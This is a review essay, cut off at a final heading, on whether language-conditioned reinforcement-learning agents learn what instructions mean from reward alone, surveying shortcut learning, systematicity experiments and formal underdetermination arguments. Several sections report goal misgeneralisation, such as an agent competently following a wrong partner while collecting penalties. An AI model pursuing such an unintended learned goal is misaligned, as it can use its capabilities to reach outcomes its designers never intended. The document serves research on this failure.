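# Whether Agents Trained Only on Reward Learn What Instructions Mean

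## How an agent learns instructions from reward, and what could go wrong

Language-conditioned reinforcement learning teaches an agent, such as a game character or a robot, to follow instructions. The agent observes its surroundings, receives a short instruction like "find the red ball", and acts. When it does what the instruction asks, it earns a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust its behaviour. When it does something else, it earns nothing or receives a penalty. Nobody tells it what "red" or "ball" means. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that succeeds has learned the meaning of the words or some simpler habit that happened to earn rewards in the rooms where it trained.

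Programmers used to write the meanings of words into the code by hand. Terry Winograd did this for every word in SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) points out that SHRDLU therefore could not pick up new concepts. An agent that learns from reward doesn't need these hand-written meanings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates language-conditional work, in which the text is part of the task, from work in which the text only helps, as a game manual might. Ignoring a manual slows an agent's learning, whereas ignoring an instruction should make the agent fail. If the training is carelessly designed, however, the agent may succeed anyway.

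### What the reward reinforces

The state *s* describes the world at one moment, including where the agent is, where each object is, and what each object looks like. The agent usually receives only part of this information, as an observation *o* such as a camera image. It also receives the instruction *l*. Its learned policy, π(*a* | *o*, *l*), gives the probability of each possible action *a* for that observation and instruction. The reward, R(*s*, *l*), depends on both the state and the instruction. In a room with a red ball and a blue box, touching the ball earns 1 under "find the red ball" and −1 under "find the blue box", even though the state is the same. When reward is the only training signal, the agent can learn about the meaning of instructions only from how the reward depends on *l*.

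Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, l) ]

The sum runs over the time steps of an episode. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward, and the expectation E averages over instructions, starting positions and chance. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) apply the same idea by giving each training example its own reward function: 1 for stopping in the right state, −1 for stopping in a wrong one or attempting an impossible move, and a small penalty for every other step.

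Most of the agents below learn by policy gradient, which nudges the network's weights in the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l) · Gₜ ]

where Gₜ is the discounted reward from step *t* onwards. Suppose an agent that still moves almost at random bumps into the red ball. The update makes each turn and step on the way there more probable, given what the camera showed and what the text was. Had it bumped into the box, the update would have made them less probable. In practice most algorithms first subtract a running estimate of the return, so that only better-than-expected outcomes push the probabilities up.

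The update formula has no term for why an action was rewarded. Because the ball is somewhere new in every episode, no fixed route earns reward for long, and the network has to use what the ball looks like. But the ball's redness and roundness are both visible on every rewarded approach. The update strengthens whichever internal features drove the approach, whether or not they match the one the designers intended.

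### Three things called reward-only training

Papers use "learning from reward" for training regimes that differ a good deal in where meaning could have come from.

An agent trained only on reward, in the strict sense, starts from random weights and has reward as its only objective. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained such an agent on 56 single-word instructions in a simulated 3D room. The agent received +10 for bumping into the correct one of two objects and −10 for bumping into the wrong one. It learned slowly at first, then quickly, and ended up choosing the correct object reliably.

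In a looser sense, "trained only on reward" also covers agents with added prediction objectives. Hermann and colleagues, working in much the same simulated world in the same year, found that their agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It began to learn words once they added auxiliary tasks. One was to predict the next camera image from the current image and action, which carries no information about words. Another was to predict the words of the instruction from the current view, which teaches the agent at least a little vocabulary by linking words to sights independently of the reward. The contrast shows that learning from reward alone is fragile, but not that it must fail, because the two set-ups also differed in reward size and episode length, among other things.

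In the loosest sense of "trained only on reward," the model has already read a great deal of text before it receives any reward. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, was rewarded for completing tasks in a grid world presented only through written descriptions. It passed 80% success after 250,000 steps. A version of the same network that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still under 20% after 1.5 million steps. Anything Flan-T5 knew about "red" by the end was therefore not learned from reward alone.

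Some systems fall outside all three and add a source of meaning besides the reward for success. Misra and colleagues note that an agent exploring at random is unlikely to reach the goal because each task takes many steps, so they used recorded demonstrations of the instructed task to shape the reward. Luketina and colleagues describe agents whose reward function was itself learned from pairs of instructions and goal states.

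### The red ball

In the simplest version of the strict case, the instruction is "find the red ball", and every distractor (an object that earns no reward) differs from the target in both colour and shape, such as a blue box or a green key. A policy that goes to the red object, one that goes to the ball, and one that goes to the object that is both red and a ball all earn exactly the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this situation, calling a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution.

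"Red ball" is the intended concept, the reading that the designers meant, applied correctly wherever it applies. "Red thing" and "ball" are shortcuts, which are rules that earn the same or nearly the same reward in training but differ from the intended concept elsewhere. The term "shortcut" comes from work on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a network sorts shapes correctly by using their location, because each category always appears in the same part of the image. Nothing in the training images shows that shape is the intended basis for sorting, and the network's accuracy falls to chance when location is controlled.

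New rooms can pull the three readings apart, though no single room does the whole job.

| Objects in the room | "Red thing" policy goes to | "Ball" policy goes to | "Red ball" policy goes to | What the room separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball, blue box (training) | red ball | red ball | red ball | nothing |
| Red box, blue ball | red box | blue ball | no valid target | "red thing" from "ball" |
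| Red ball, red box | either | red ball | red ball | "red thing" from the other two |
| Red ball, blue ball | red ball | either | red ball | "ball" from the other two |

An agent that follows only colour may go to either red object, so it still picks the red ball about half the time. One success in the room with the red box is weak evidence, but five in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. The room with a red box and a blue ball shows whether colour or shape has more influence on the agent's choice. However, an agent that has the full concept would find no red ball there, so choosing the closest match would not prove that it lacked the concept.

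A fourth possibility is that the agent never uses the text. If the instruction is always "find the red ball", a policy that acts on the scene alone earns full reward. *BabyAI* (2018), a widely used grid-world benchmark, includes a level with a single object in an empty room, which an agent can solve without understanding language. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise notes that pictures alone suffice for its red-ball level. The agent has to use the words only when colour and object vary from one instruction to the next. Even then, it may rely on an irrelevant cue instead. A crossed test checks for this by pairing an instruction with a cue that accompanied a different instruction in training.

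Designers can also choose distractors during training that nearly match the target, so that one word of the instruction isn't enough to identify it. For "pick the pink striped ladder", Hermann and colleagues might place a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush in the room, with a penalty for picking any of them. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on reward alone and likewise used rooms where the wrong object shared the target's colour or shape, so the agent needed both words.

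When training doesn't separate colour from shape, an agent may learn to follow either one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran a test similar to the red-ball test, but with reward alone and no instructions. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, in 89% of 102 runs. In the 2017 word-learning study, Hill and colleagues taught their agent a nonsense word, "dax", that always referred to a black pencil, then made it choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. After training on eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent favoured the fork, which matched in colour. It favoured the pencil only after training on twenty shape words and no colour words.

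Hill and colleagues suggest that agents favour colour because the pixel values encode it directly, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because shape outweighed colour in a study with similar inputs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also fed raw colour images to convolutional networks, rewarded them for reaching objects such as a red cross in a maze, and tested them on pairs of objects. Their agents received no instructions either, but the lesson also applies to agents that do. Which shortcut an agent learns depends on details of the images and the training history, and a designer cannot count on predicting it.

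### Kinds of shift

A shortcut does no harm until the agent leaves the training distribution, and it can leave in several ways. For an agent trained on "find the red ball":

- **New wording** asks for the same thing differently, as in "go and get the crimson ball".
- **New combination** joins familiar words for the first time, such as "blue key" after training on blue balls and red keys.
- **New object** brings in something absent from training, either a ball of unfamiliar appearance or a thing with an unfamiliar name.
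- **New scene** changes the surroundings, for example the lighting or the layout, and leaves the task alone.
- **New language** replaces every word at once: "trouve la balle rouge".

Benchmarks for robots and games make similar distinctions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) has separate axes for rephrased instructions, altered scenes and altered task objects. It counts a new colour as a change to both vision and meaning when the instruction mentions the colour. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test set of training instructions reworded with new vocabulary and syntax, though its agent also relies on plans that a language model writes.

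These distinctions matter because an agent can succeed under one kind of shift and fail under another, so a claim that it generalises cannot be checked unless it specifies the shift. Carta and colleagues tested their reward-trained Flan-T5 on most of these shifts. Its success rate did not change with nouns absent from training, and fell by 13% with invented names like "faze dax". When the experimenters replaced the action commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 0.12. On an untrained sequence of two pick-up tasks, its success rate was 0.12, against 0.05 for random actions, but it had never mastered the related sequences in training, so this result is weak evidence about its ability to combine tasks. With the whole environment in French, it reached 0.02 on a simple navigation task where random actions reach 0.30.

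### Failing to act and acting on the wrong goal

An agent that loses reward in a new room may have failed in one of two ways, and its score may be zero in both cases. If the red ball is on a patterned carpet and the agent turns in circles until time runs out, this is a capability failure, which means the agent behaves incompetently in a new situation. If the agent instead walks past the ball, avoids the furniture and stops at a red box, this is goal misgeneralisation, which means it competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation after training on a correct reward.

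*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had learned by reinforcement to visit coloured spheres in the right order while a partner that knew the order went ahead of it. When the researchers flipped its camera image upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly around every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty, even though it could see the penalties. The agent scored far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by standing still or moving at random. The reward had been right throughout, since training never rewarded the agent for following anybody.

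"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require the network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues' best-known case is a game agent that runs past the coin it was trained to collect, and they grant that more than one unintended goal can fit the same behaviour.

Current robots show both kinds of failure, though their training is far from reward-only. In *APT* (2026), π0.5, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations per task, sometimes failed to pick up an unfamiliar target and sometimes grasped a different object. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports that the same kind of policy succeeded in 20 of 40 trials on training instructions and 6 of 40 on held-out ones. In one held-out trial, it reached for a blue cube when the instruction named a red one. A single trial is weak evidence, and the drop in success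 does not by itself show which kind of failure was more common.

A wrong goal is a more serious safety problem than incompetence. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Making agents more capable may not solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of how the world changes and what is rewarded. Improving its model of the world makes the agent more competent, but if its model of reward is biased, the agent also becomes more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

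### Where researchers part ways

Some researchers hold that reward alone can teach an agent what instructions mean if the training world is varied enough, because misreadings then stop earning reward. Others answer that reward leaves the meaning undetermined, since rules that produce the same behavior in every training room can still produce different behavior elsewhere. A third group holds that meaning has to come from pretraining on text, and that reward then connects words the model already knows to things and actions. A fourth group looks to other training signals, such as prediction or demonstration, or to structure that designers build into the network. These groups disagree on what the tests show about the concepts an agent has learned, how much variety training needs, and whether reward teaches meaning better than demonstration does.

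## The case that reward in a varied world is enough

On the most optimistic of these views, an ordinary neural network can learn what instructions mean from reward alone if its training world is varied enough, because variety stops shortcuts such as "go to the red thing" from earning reward. The network could add exceptions to such a rule, but it would need more of them for each new object, whereas a rule that treats "red" and "ball" separately needs none. With enough combinations in training, learning the concepts separately becomes the easiest way to earn reward, and the agent can then combine them in ways it has never encountered.

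Critics of neural networks have long doubted that last step. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. Many researchers have since argued that a network needs built-in symbol-like machinery to achieve it. *Emergent Systematic Generalization in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), a version of their *Environmental Drivers* study, argues instead that whether a plain network becomes systematic can depend on what it experiences.

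### Single words

The 2017 word-learning study shows how much an agent can learn from reward about single words, before any are combined. In the peer-reviewed version, *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* by Hill, Clark and colleagues (2020), each word enters the network as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1, so before training "pencil" is no closer to "fork" than to "blue". After training, the network's internal codes formed clusters, such as colour words and shape words. Nobody had labelled these classes, so the clusters can only have come from which sights earned reward with which words.

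Agents also learned new words more easily when they already knew more words. Hill and colleagues compared an agent that knew 20 words with one that knew only two. Both could already see and move, but the first learned further words faster. The researchers suggest that as the network specialises in, say, shapes, fewer meanings remain plausible for the next word. Their learning curves show only the best five of 16 copies with different settings, so they are evidence that reward can work but don't show how often it does.

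The "dax" test from the same study supports this position, since the agent's preference for colour or shape depended on which words it had learned. Hill and colleagues conclude that the mix of training words probably matters more than the type of network, as a defender of the position would hope. But the test also points to a problem, because no reward ever settled whether "dax" meant the colour or the shape. A defender would answer that the training world was incomplete and that adding a few blue daxes would fix it.

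### Lifting and putting

The agent in the 2019 study is deliberately simple. A three-layer convolutional network processes the image. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, turns the words of the instruction into 128 numbers. Both outputs feed a second LSTM, which keeps track of earlier steps in the episode. One layer uses the second LSTM's state to compute the probability of each action, and another uses it to estimate the return. No part of the network separates verbs from nouns or colours from shapes.

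The training method is a form of actor-critic learning, in which the estimated return (the critic) serves as the baseline for judging the actions. Many copies of the agent act in separate rooms and send their experience to a central learner. Because the copies run slightly outdated policies, the learner weights their experience using the ratio

ρₜ = π(aₜ | oₜ, l) / μ(aₜ | oₜ, l)

where π is the learner's current policy and μ is the policy of the copy that acted. An action that the current policy would rarely take therefore counts for less.

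Hill and colleagues first tested whether an agent could apply a verb to nouns it had not been paired with in training. They used a simulated 3D room with everyday objects and 26 possible actions. Each trial offered two objects, one of which matched the instruction. To "find a helicopter", the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep looking at it for five time steps without picking it up. To "lift a helicopter", the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. The right object earned a reward, and the wrong one ended the episode without a reward. During training, the agent learned to find every object but to lift only about thirty. Twelve others, including the helicopter, a bus and a vase, were targets only for "find".

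When the researchers then asked the agent to lift those twelve objects, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. This rules out a policy that tied the behaviour to the object and ignored the verb. The agent had only been trained to look at a helicopter, for example, so such a policy would have looked at it without lifting it. The agent did just as well in a variant where it had learned to lift things only by colour ("lift a green object") and then had to lift them by name.

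Putting is harder than lifting, because the agent has to carry the object somewhere and set it down. The room now held a bed, a tray and three smaller objects. The agent practised lifting all the small objects in the set but practised putting only about twenty of them on the bed or tray. It succeeded over 90% of the time when asked to put the other objects there, such as a teddy or a plate. Hill and colleagues warn that control in this room is far simpler than in reality. The movements for lifting do not depend on an object's shape, so part of what looks like a general concept of lifting may be a motor routine that works on any object.

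### "Not a box"

Negation is a harder test because "not" doesn't refer to an object the agent can see. The room again held two objects, and the instruction was either "find a box" or "find [something that is] not a box", which meant the agent should go to the other object. The agent received positive instructions about every object but negated ones about only some. Hill and colleagues then tested it on negated instructions using the remaining words, which were the same eight in every condition. Guessing would be right half the time.

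| Words negated in training | Accuracy on training instructions | Accuracy on newly negated words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six words the agent did worse than chance. Told to find something that was not a teddy, it was more likely to go to the teddy. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned negation as a list:

not x = { y ∈ X₁ : y ≠ x }

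Here X₁ is the set of words that the agent heard negated in training. If those words are basketball, book, bottle, candle, comb and block, then "not a book" means "a basketball, bottle, candle, comb or block". This shortcut works as long as the other object in the room is on the list. In a test room with a teddy and a racket, neither object is on the list, so the list alone would leave the agent indifferent and should give a score near 0.50. The further drop to 0.40 may come from the word "teddy", since going to the teddy had earned a reward in every positive trial that used the word. The researchers offer the list as a guess and did not test it.

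In the table, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks from 0.60 to 0.13 as the number of words grows, which fits the argument for variety well. With a hundred objects, the rule "go to the other one" is a simpler way to earn reward than a list of every object. However, the 100-word set consisted largely of different things from the 40-word set, such as furniture and kitchen appliances, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of words from the effect of the kind of object.

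León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) obtained negation from six objects in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so a hundred is not a fixed requirement. They trained agents by reward in two grid worlds, using a formal language instead of English, and then tested them in rooms with one rewarding and one penalised object. The instruction sometimes pointed to the rewarding object and sometimes, deceptively, to the penalised one. An agent that follows instructions should earn much more in the first case, while one that ignores them should earn the same in both. After training on six objects, a standard network averaged 3.82 with reliable negated instructions and 3.81 with deceptive ones, on a scale where a random walker earns 1. It had learned to collect rewards quickly while ignoring the instructions. A network whose filters matched the size of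 the grid's tiles averaged 2.20 and 0.44, though results varied considerably across the five runs.

León and colleagues also tried the type of image network that Hill and colleagues had used. It generalised negation from 20 objects, but only if the experimenters periodically tested it on a separate set of objects and kept the weights that did best there. This supports the claim that reward can teach an abstract word, but it weakens the claim that variety explains the generalisation, because the type of network and the use of objects outside the training set to choose the weights also mattered. In one of the two worlds, the instructions contained a picture of the object instead of its name, so those agents learned what "not" does without learning any nouns.

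### What the agent sees while it learns

An agent's training can be made more varied without adding words. Hill and colleagues argue that an agent moving through a 3D room gets much of this variety automatically, because every step shows it the same object from a new angle. To test this, they built a version of the putting task in a flat grid, where the agent saw the whole grid from above. In both worlds, they gave the agent ten objects but let it practise putting only three of them on the bed. They trained five copies of the agent in each condition.

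| Task | What the agent saw | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | Whole grid from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Putting | Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Putting | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Colour and shape | Whole grid from above | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Centring the grid on the agent closed most of the gap in the putting task. This view also hides part of the room, so the gain might have come from the agent having to build a better memory. To test this, the researchers ran a control in which the centred view was large enough to show everything. Accuracy was 0.64, which suggests that the gain came from the point of view rather than from hiding part of the room. In the task of finding a new combination of colour and shape, the 3D room's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but with five copies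 of the agent in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The putting scores also show how much practising with only a few objects limits the agent, even in the richer world. In the 3D room, the agent scored 0.63 after practising with three objects and more than 0.90 after practising with about twenty. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as whether there was a tray, but the agent did better with more objects, as the position predicts.

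In a final comparison, Hill and colleagues tested the agent against a classifier with almost the same network. The classifier saw only the opening image of each episode and learned from labels whether the left or right object matched the instruction. On new combinations of colour and shape, it scored 0.80 and the agent scored 1.00, a clear difference across five copies of each. The researchers credit the agent's many views of each object, which act like extra training data. The comparison does not show that training on reward works better than training on labels, because the agent also saw far more images and could walk up to the objects before choosing.

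### More words, more objects

Other groups have repeated the basic result in rooms with more objects. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find whichever of four objects an instruction named, with its words given as one-hot vectors. They used 20 of the 25 pairings of five colours and five shapes and held back the other five, such as "black sphere". The agents reached the researchers' standard, an average reward of 9 out of 10, on the trained pairs after about 67,000 episodes and on the held-out pairs after about 95,000. So they learned to recombine the words, but only after some 28,000 more episodes on pairs they had already mastered.

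More training on the same pairs can also do harm. Lin and colleagues tested their agents, without further training, on three-word instructions such as "red sphere cylinder", where each target joined two shapes. On unfamiliar combinations, an agent trained on pairs for 67,000 episodes averaged −5.1, and one trained for about 169,000 averaged −23.2. A third agent spent 168,000 episodes on single words, going to anything blue or to any cube, and then just 600 on pairs. It averaged 5.5. This is some of the best evidence for the position, because the agent with more varied instructions did far better than one with about the same amount of training. An agent told only "blue" has to ignore shape, which "blue cube" never requires. Lin and colleagues also report that practice with single words made learning the held-out pairs about 20 times faster, but that figure leaves out the 168,000 episodes of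 practice.

Relations between objects were much harder to learn. Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, taught agents eight determiners, including "few", "many" and "those", and eight prepositions, including "above", "behind" and "between". Agents learned the determiners in under a million episodes and succeeded on 76–79% of held-out instructions, nearly matching the 80% success rate at which training stopped. Agents trained on all eight prepositions at once were still choosing among the four targets at chance after 3.5 million episodes. Agents that started with four prepositions and then moved on to eight learned them in 2.87 million episodes and succeeded on 76% of held-out instructions. After 100,000 further episodes on instructions that combined determiners and prepositions, such as "a red cube above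 many black cubes", an agent succeeded 53% of the time in a world with 160,000 possible instructions.

The failure with prepositions complicates the argument for variety, because the agents that failed had the most varied training from the start. In a varied world, an agent loses reward for wrong readings only once it can earn some, and it may never get that far, as Hermann and colleagues also found before they added prediction tasks. Both the amount of variety and the order in which it is introduced therefore matter. How much variety is enough in principle is a question for theorems as well as experiments.

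### When reward is the only link

In most of these worlds, an agent might learn something about words from what appears alongside them. If "ball" comes up only when there is a ball in the room, an agent could learn the pairing without any reward. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduces Messenger, a game designed to remove this clue. The player moves on a small grid, picks up a message from one character and delivers it to another while avoiding an enemy. A written manual explains who plays which role, and the roles change from game to game. The characters appear as arbitrary symbols, and the player does not know which symbol is the "mage".

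In some of the games, the same three characters always appear together. The words "mage", "orb" and "sword" then occur equally often with all three symbols, so the agent cannot match words to symbols by counting and can only find out by acting. If the manual contains the sentence "the mage has the message", and the agent gets the message by touching a certain symbol, then that symbol is the mage.

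The researchers' agent, EMMA, has a component made for this matching. For each symbol *e* on the grid it computes a query vector *q*ₑ, and for each description *i* in the manual a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It then represents the symbol as a weighted mix of the values:

xₑ = Σᵢ γᵢ vᵢ, with γ = softmax(qₑ · kᵢ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The better a symbol's query matches a description's key, the more that description shapes how the agent treats the symbol. Reward adjusts the queries, keys and values together.

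EMMA won 95% of the training games with moving characters where counting can't match descriptions to symbols, and 96% of the others. A version that relied on counting won 22% and 85%. EMMA had evidently learned the link between descriptions and symbols from reward. Hanjie and colleagues then tested EMMA on games that gave characters new roles, so that a mage who was the goal in a test game had never been the goal in training. EMMA won 85% of these games. An earlier model without the matching component had won 94% of the training games but won only 0.3% of the new ones, less than the 2.1% won with random moves. It had learned which characters to approach and which to avoid, and it seems to have kept doing so regardless of the manual.

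That contrast counts against the view that variety is enough for an ordinary network. Both models learned from the same 44 training games and the same rewards, but only the one with the specialised design coped with new roles. EMMA also had help from BERT, a language model pretrained on text, which it used with fixed weights to read the manual. BERT could supply the similarity between "mage" and "wizard", though not which symbol was the mage. Similarities of this kind probably explain much of EMMA's 75% win rate with synonyms it had not met in training.

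Even so, EMMA struggled with two kinds of description. When the researchers replaced some descriptions with negated ones, such as "the mage is not the message", its win rate on new games fell to 59% on average and varied widely between training runs. In the hardest version of the game, two mages may appear, and only their movement shows which is the enemy. EMMA won 10% of new games in this version, compared with 84% for expert human players. A model given the correct match between descriptions and characters won 80%, so the difficulty lay mainly in connecting words like "fleeing" to what the characters did. Messenger is still used as a test bed, for instance in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025), where agents ground words through changes in the game as well as through reward.

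### Where the evidence is weakest

The language in the reward-only experiments is far more regular than ordinary speech. Instructions follow fixed templates, and Lin and colleagues also fed colour and shape words into separate slots, so their agents never had to discover that "red" and "cube" are different sorts of word. Messenger's manuals draw on thousands of sentences written by people, but a pretrained model processed those.

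Hill and colleagues found that agents did not need language to generalise to new combinations of colour and shape. To test whether regular language teaches agents to break the world into parts, they used a grid game in which the agent had to collect all four objects of one type and none of another. Some agents were told the type, while others had to discover it from the first reward. In episodes where the first pick was right, the two groups scored 0.88 and 0.87 on new combinations. The result leaves open whether a reward-only agent could cope with loose or unfamiliar phrasing.

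The rooms are also sparse. With two objects present, an agent can often succeed by recognising the wrong one and choosing the other, and a score of 0.78 on negation is less impressive when guessing gives 0.50. The colour and shape tests always included a correct object. An agent that counts how many words of the instruction fit each object would pass them all, because the red ball matches two words and every other object matches at most one. If the room had no red ball, the same agent would go to a red box.

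A more philosophical objection is that the agents are only interpolating, filling gaps between familiar examples without grasping a rule. Hill and colleagues concede that one can always describe their results this way. They decline to settle the matter, but reply that the test instructions differ in category from the training ones. This reply is persuasive for "lift a helicopter", where the agent had never practised lifting helicopters. It is less persuasive for colours and shapes, where the test covered just four combinations (a red or green hat or ice lolly) and training covered the other 96.

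New words are a firmer limit, because a reward-only agent has no basis for interpreting a word that never came up in training, however varied the rooms were. One of Lin and colleagues' agents did follow instructions with five new colour words, averaging 6.9 out of 10, but it used CLIP, a text encoder pretrained on captioned images, so whatever it knew about "purple" came from the captions.

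## The case that reward leaves the meaning undetermined

Researchers who doubt that reward alone can teach meaning start from the red-ball problem, in which several readings of an instruction earn full reward in every training room. They argue that the reward does not favor any of these readings, so which one the network learns depends on its own tendencies. A more varied training world rules out some of the readings, but only if the designers thought to vary the right things.

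### Equal return

Take a policy π₁ that goes to the red ball and a policy π₂ that goes to anything red. Suppose they act alike throughout training:

π₁(*a* | *o*, *l*) = π₂(*a* | *o*, *l*) for every observation *o* and instruction *l* that occurs in training

Both policies then produce the same episodes with the same probabilities and collect the same rewards, so J(π₁) = J(π₂). Longer training doesn't help, because the policies earn the same reward in every episode, not just on average. If both earn the maximum return, the policy gradient is zero for both, so training doesn't move an agent that has settled on "anything red" towards "red ball".

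Shah and colleagues describe the same situation in terms of a network's weights. Two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Training may reach either one, depending partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. Ngo and colleagues add that these biases may favour simple goals, which may not be the ones designers want.

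A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows that very different preferences can explain the same choices. An assistant tries to learn how a traveller called Alice weighs a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It looks for three weights that explain her past bookings. Twice, Alice picked the only non-stop flight of three. Her real weights, (−1, −5, −3), explain these choices, but so do the weights (1, −5, 2), under which she enjoys paying more and flying at night. Stops are bad under both sets, and her bookings reveal little else. An assistant that finds the second set books her the worst flight on the next list. It learned from recorded choices and not from reward, so the problem isn't peculiar to reinforcement learning.

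A better variety of flights would have separated the two sets of weights, and the same is true of any two readings that somebody has thought to compare. But Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty as anticipating every relevant difference before the system meets it. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises expected return, but not training that minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable return.

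### When the scene gives the task away

The extreme case is a language-blind policy, which chooses its actions from the scene alone. How much it loses depends on how well the scene predicts the instruction. *APT* derives a bound for robots that learn by imitation, following *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

Let *v* be the camera image, *l* the instruction and *a* the demonstrated action. The entropy H(*l* | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. In bits, it is 0 if the image settles the instruction and 1 if the image leaves an even choice between two. Suppose it is at most a small number ε. The information that the instruction adds about the action, over and above the image, has two equivalent forms:

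I(*a*; *l* | *v*) = H(*a* | *v*) − H(*a* | *v*, *l*) = H(*l* | *v*) − H(*l* | *v*, *a*)

Entropy is never negative here, so the form on the right is at most H(*l* | *v*), and therefore

0 ≤ H(*a* | *v*) − H(*a* | *v*, *l*) ≤ ε

The term H(*a* | *v*, *l*) is the lowest average prediction loss a policy can reach with the instruction, and H(*a* | *v*) is the lowest it can reach without the instruction. Reading the instruction can therefore reduce the loss by at most ε.

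In robot data ε tends to be small, because each demonstration pairs a single instruction with many frames. Xu and colleagues call this a modality imbalance. Once the recorded arm nears the cup, a model can infer the instruction from the image, so only the early frames leave much doubt. *APT* also gives the example of a drawer. If one is in view, the instruction is very likely to be about opening or closing it.

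The bound shows that a network loses little by ignoring language, but not that it will ignore it. To argue that it will, *APT* relies on a further claim, that training from random weights drifts towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. Robot results fit this claim. In *LangForce* (2026), for example, a policy trained by imitation without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

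For reward, the calculation has to run over whole episodes. The version that follows is an illustration and does not come from either paper. Each episode starts with a scene *s* and an instruction *l*. Completing the instructed task earns 1, completing any other task ends the episode with 0, and a policy that reads the instruction always succeeds. The best language-blind policy guesses the likeliest task for each scene, so on average it loses

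E[ 1 − max P(*l* | *s*) ]

where the maximum is over instructions and the expectation over scenes. It loses nothing in a scene that allows only one task. If a share *p* of scenes allow *k* equally likely tasks each, the loss is *p*(1 − 1/*k*).

| Scenes that allow more than one task | Tasks in each of those scenes | Return lost by ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 10% | 2 | 5% |
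| All | 2 | 50% |
| All | 4 | 75% |

By a standard inequality, this loss is at most half of H(*l* | *s*) in bits, so a small entropy again means a small penalty. But here the entropy counts once per episode, at the start. Later frames of a demonstration reveal the instruction because the demonstrator was following it. Under reward, those frames show only the agent's own choices, so a language-blind agent learns nothing from them about what it should have done.

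If every room contains two possible tasks, an agent that ignores the instruction will therefore lose a lot of reward, provided it cannot simply try both. If touching the wrong object carries no penalty and the episode continues, a language-blind agent can visit one object and then the other. With a discount of 0.99 and 20 steps between the objects, it loses only about 9% of its return. Hill and colleagues prevented this in their word-learning study by ending the episode at the first object the agent touched. Designers can thus rule out language-blind policies fairly easily, but this still leaves all the policies that depend on the words but attach the wrong meanings to them.

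### The coin at the end of the level

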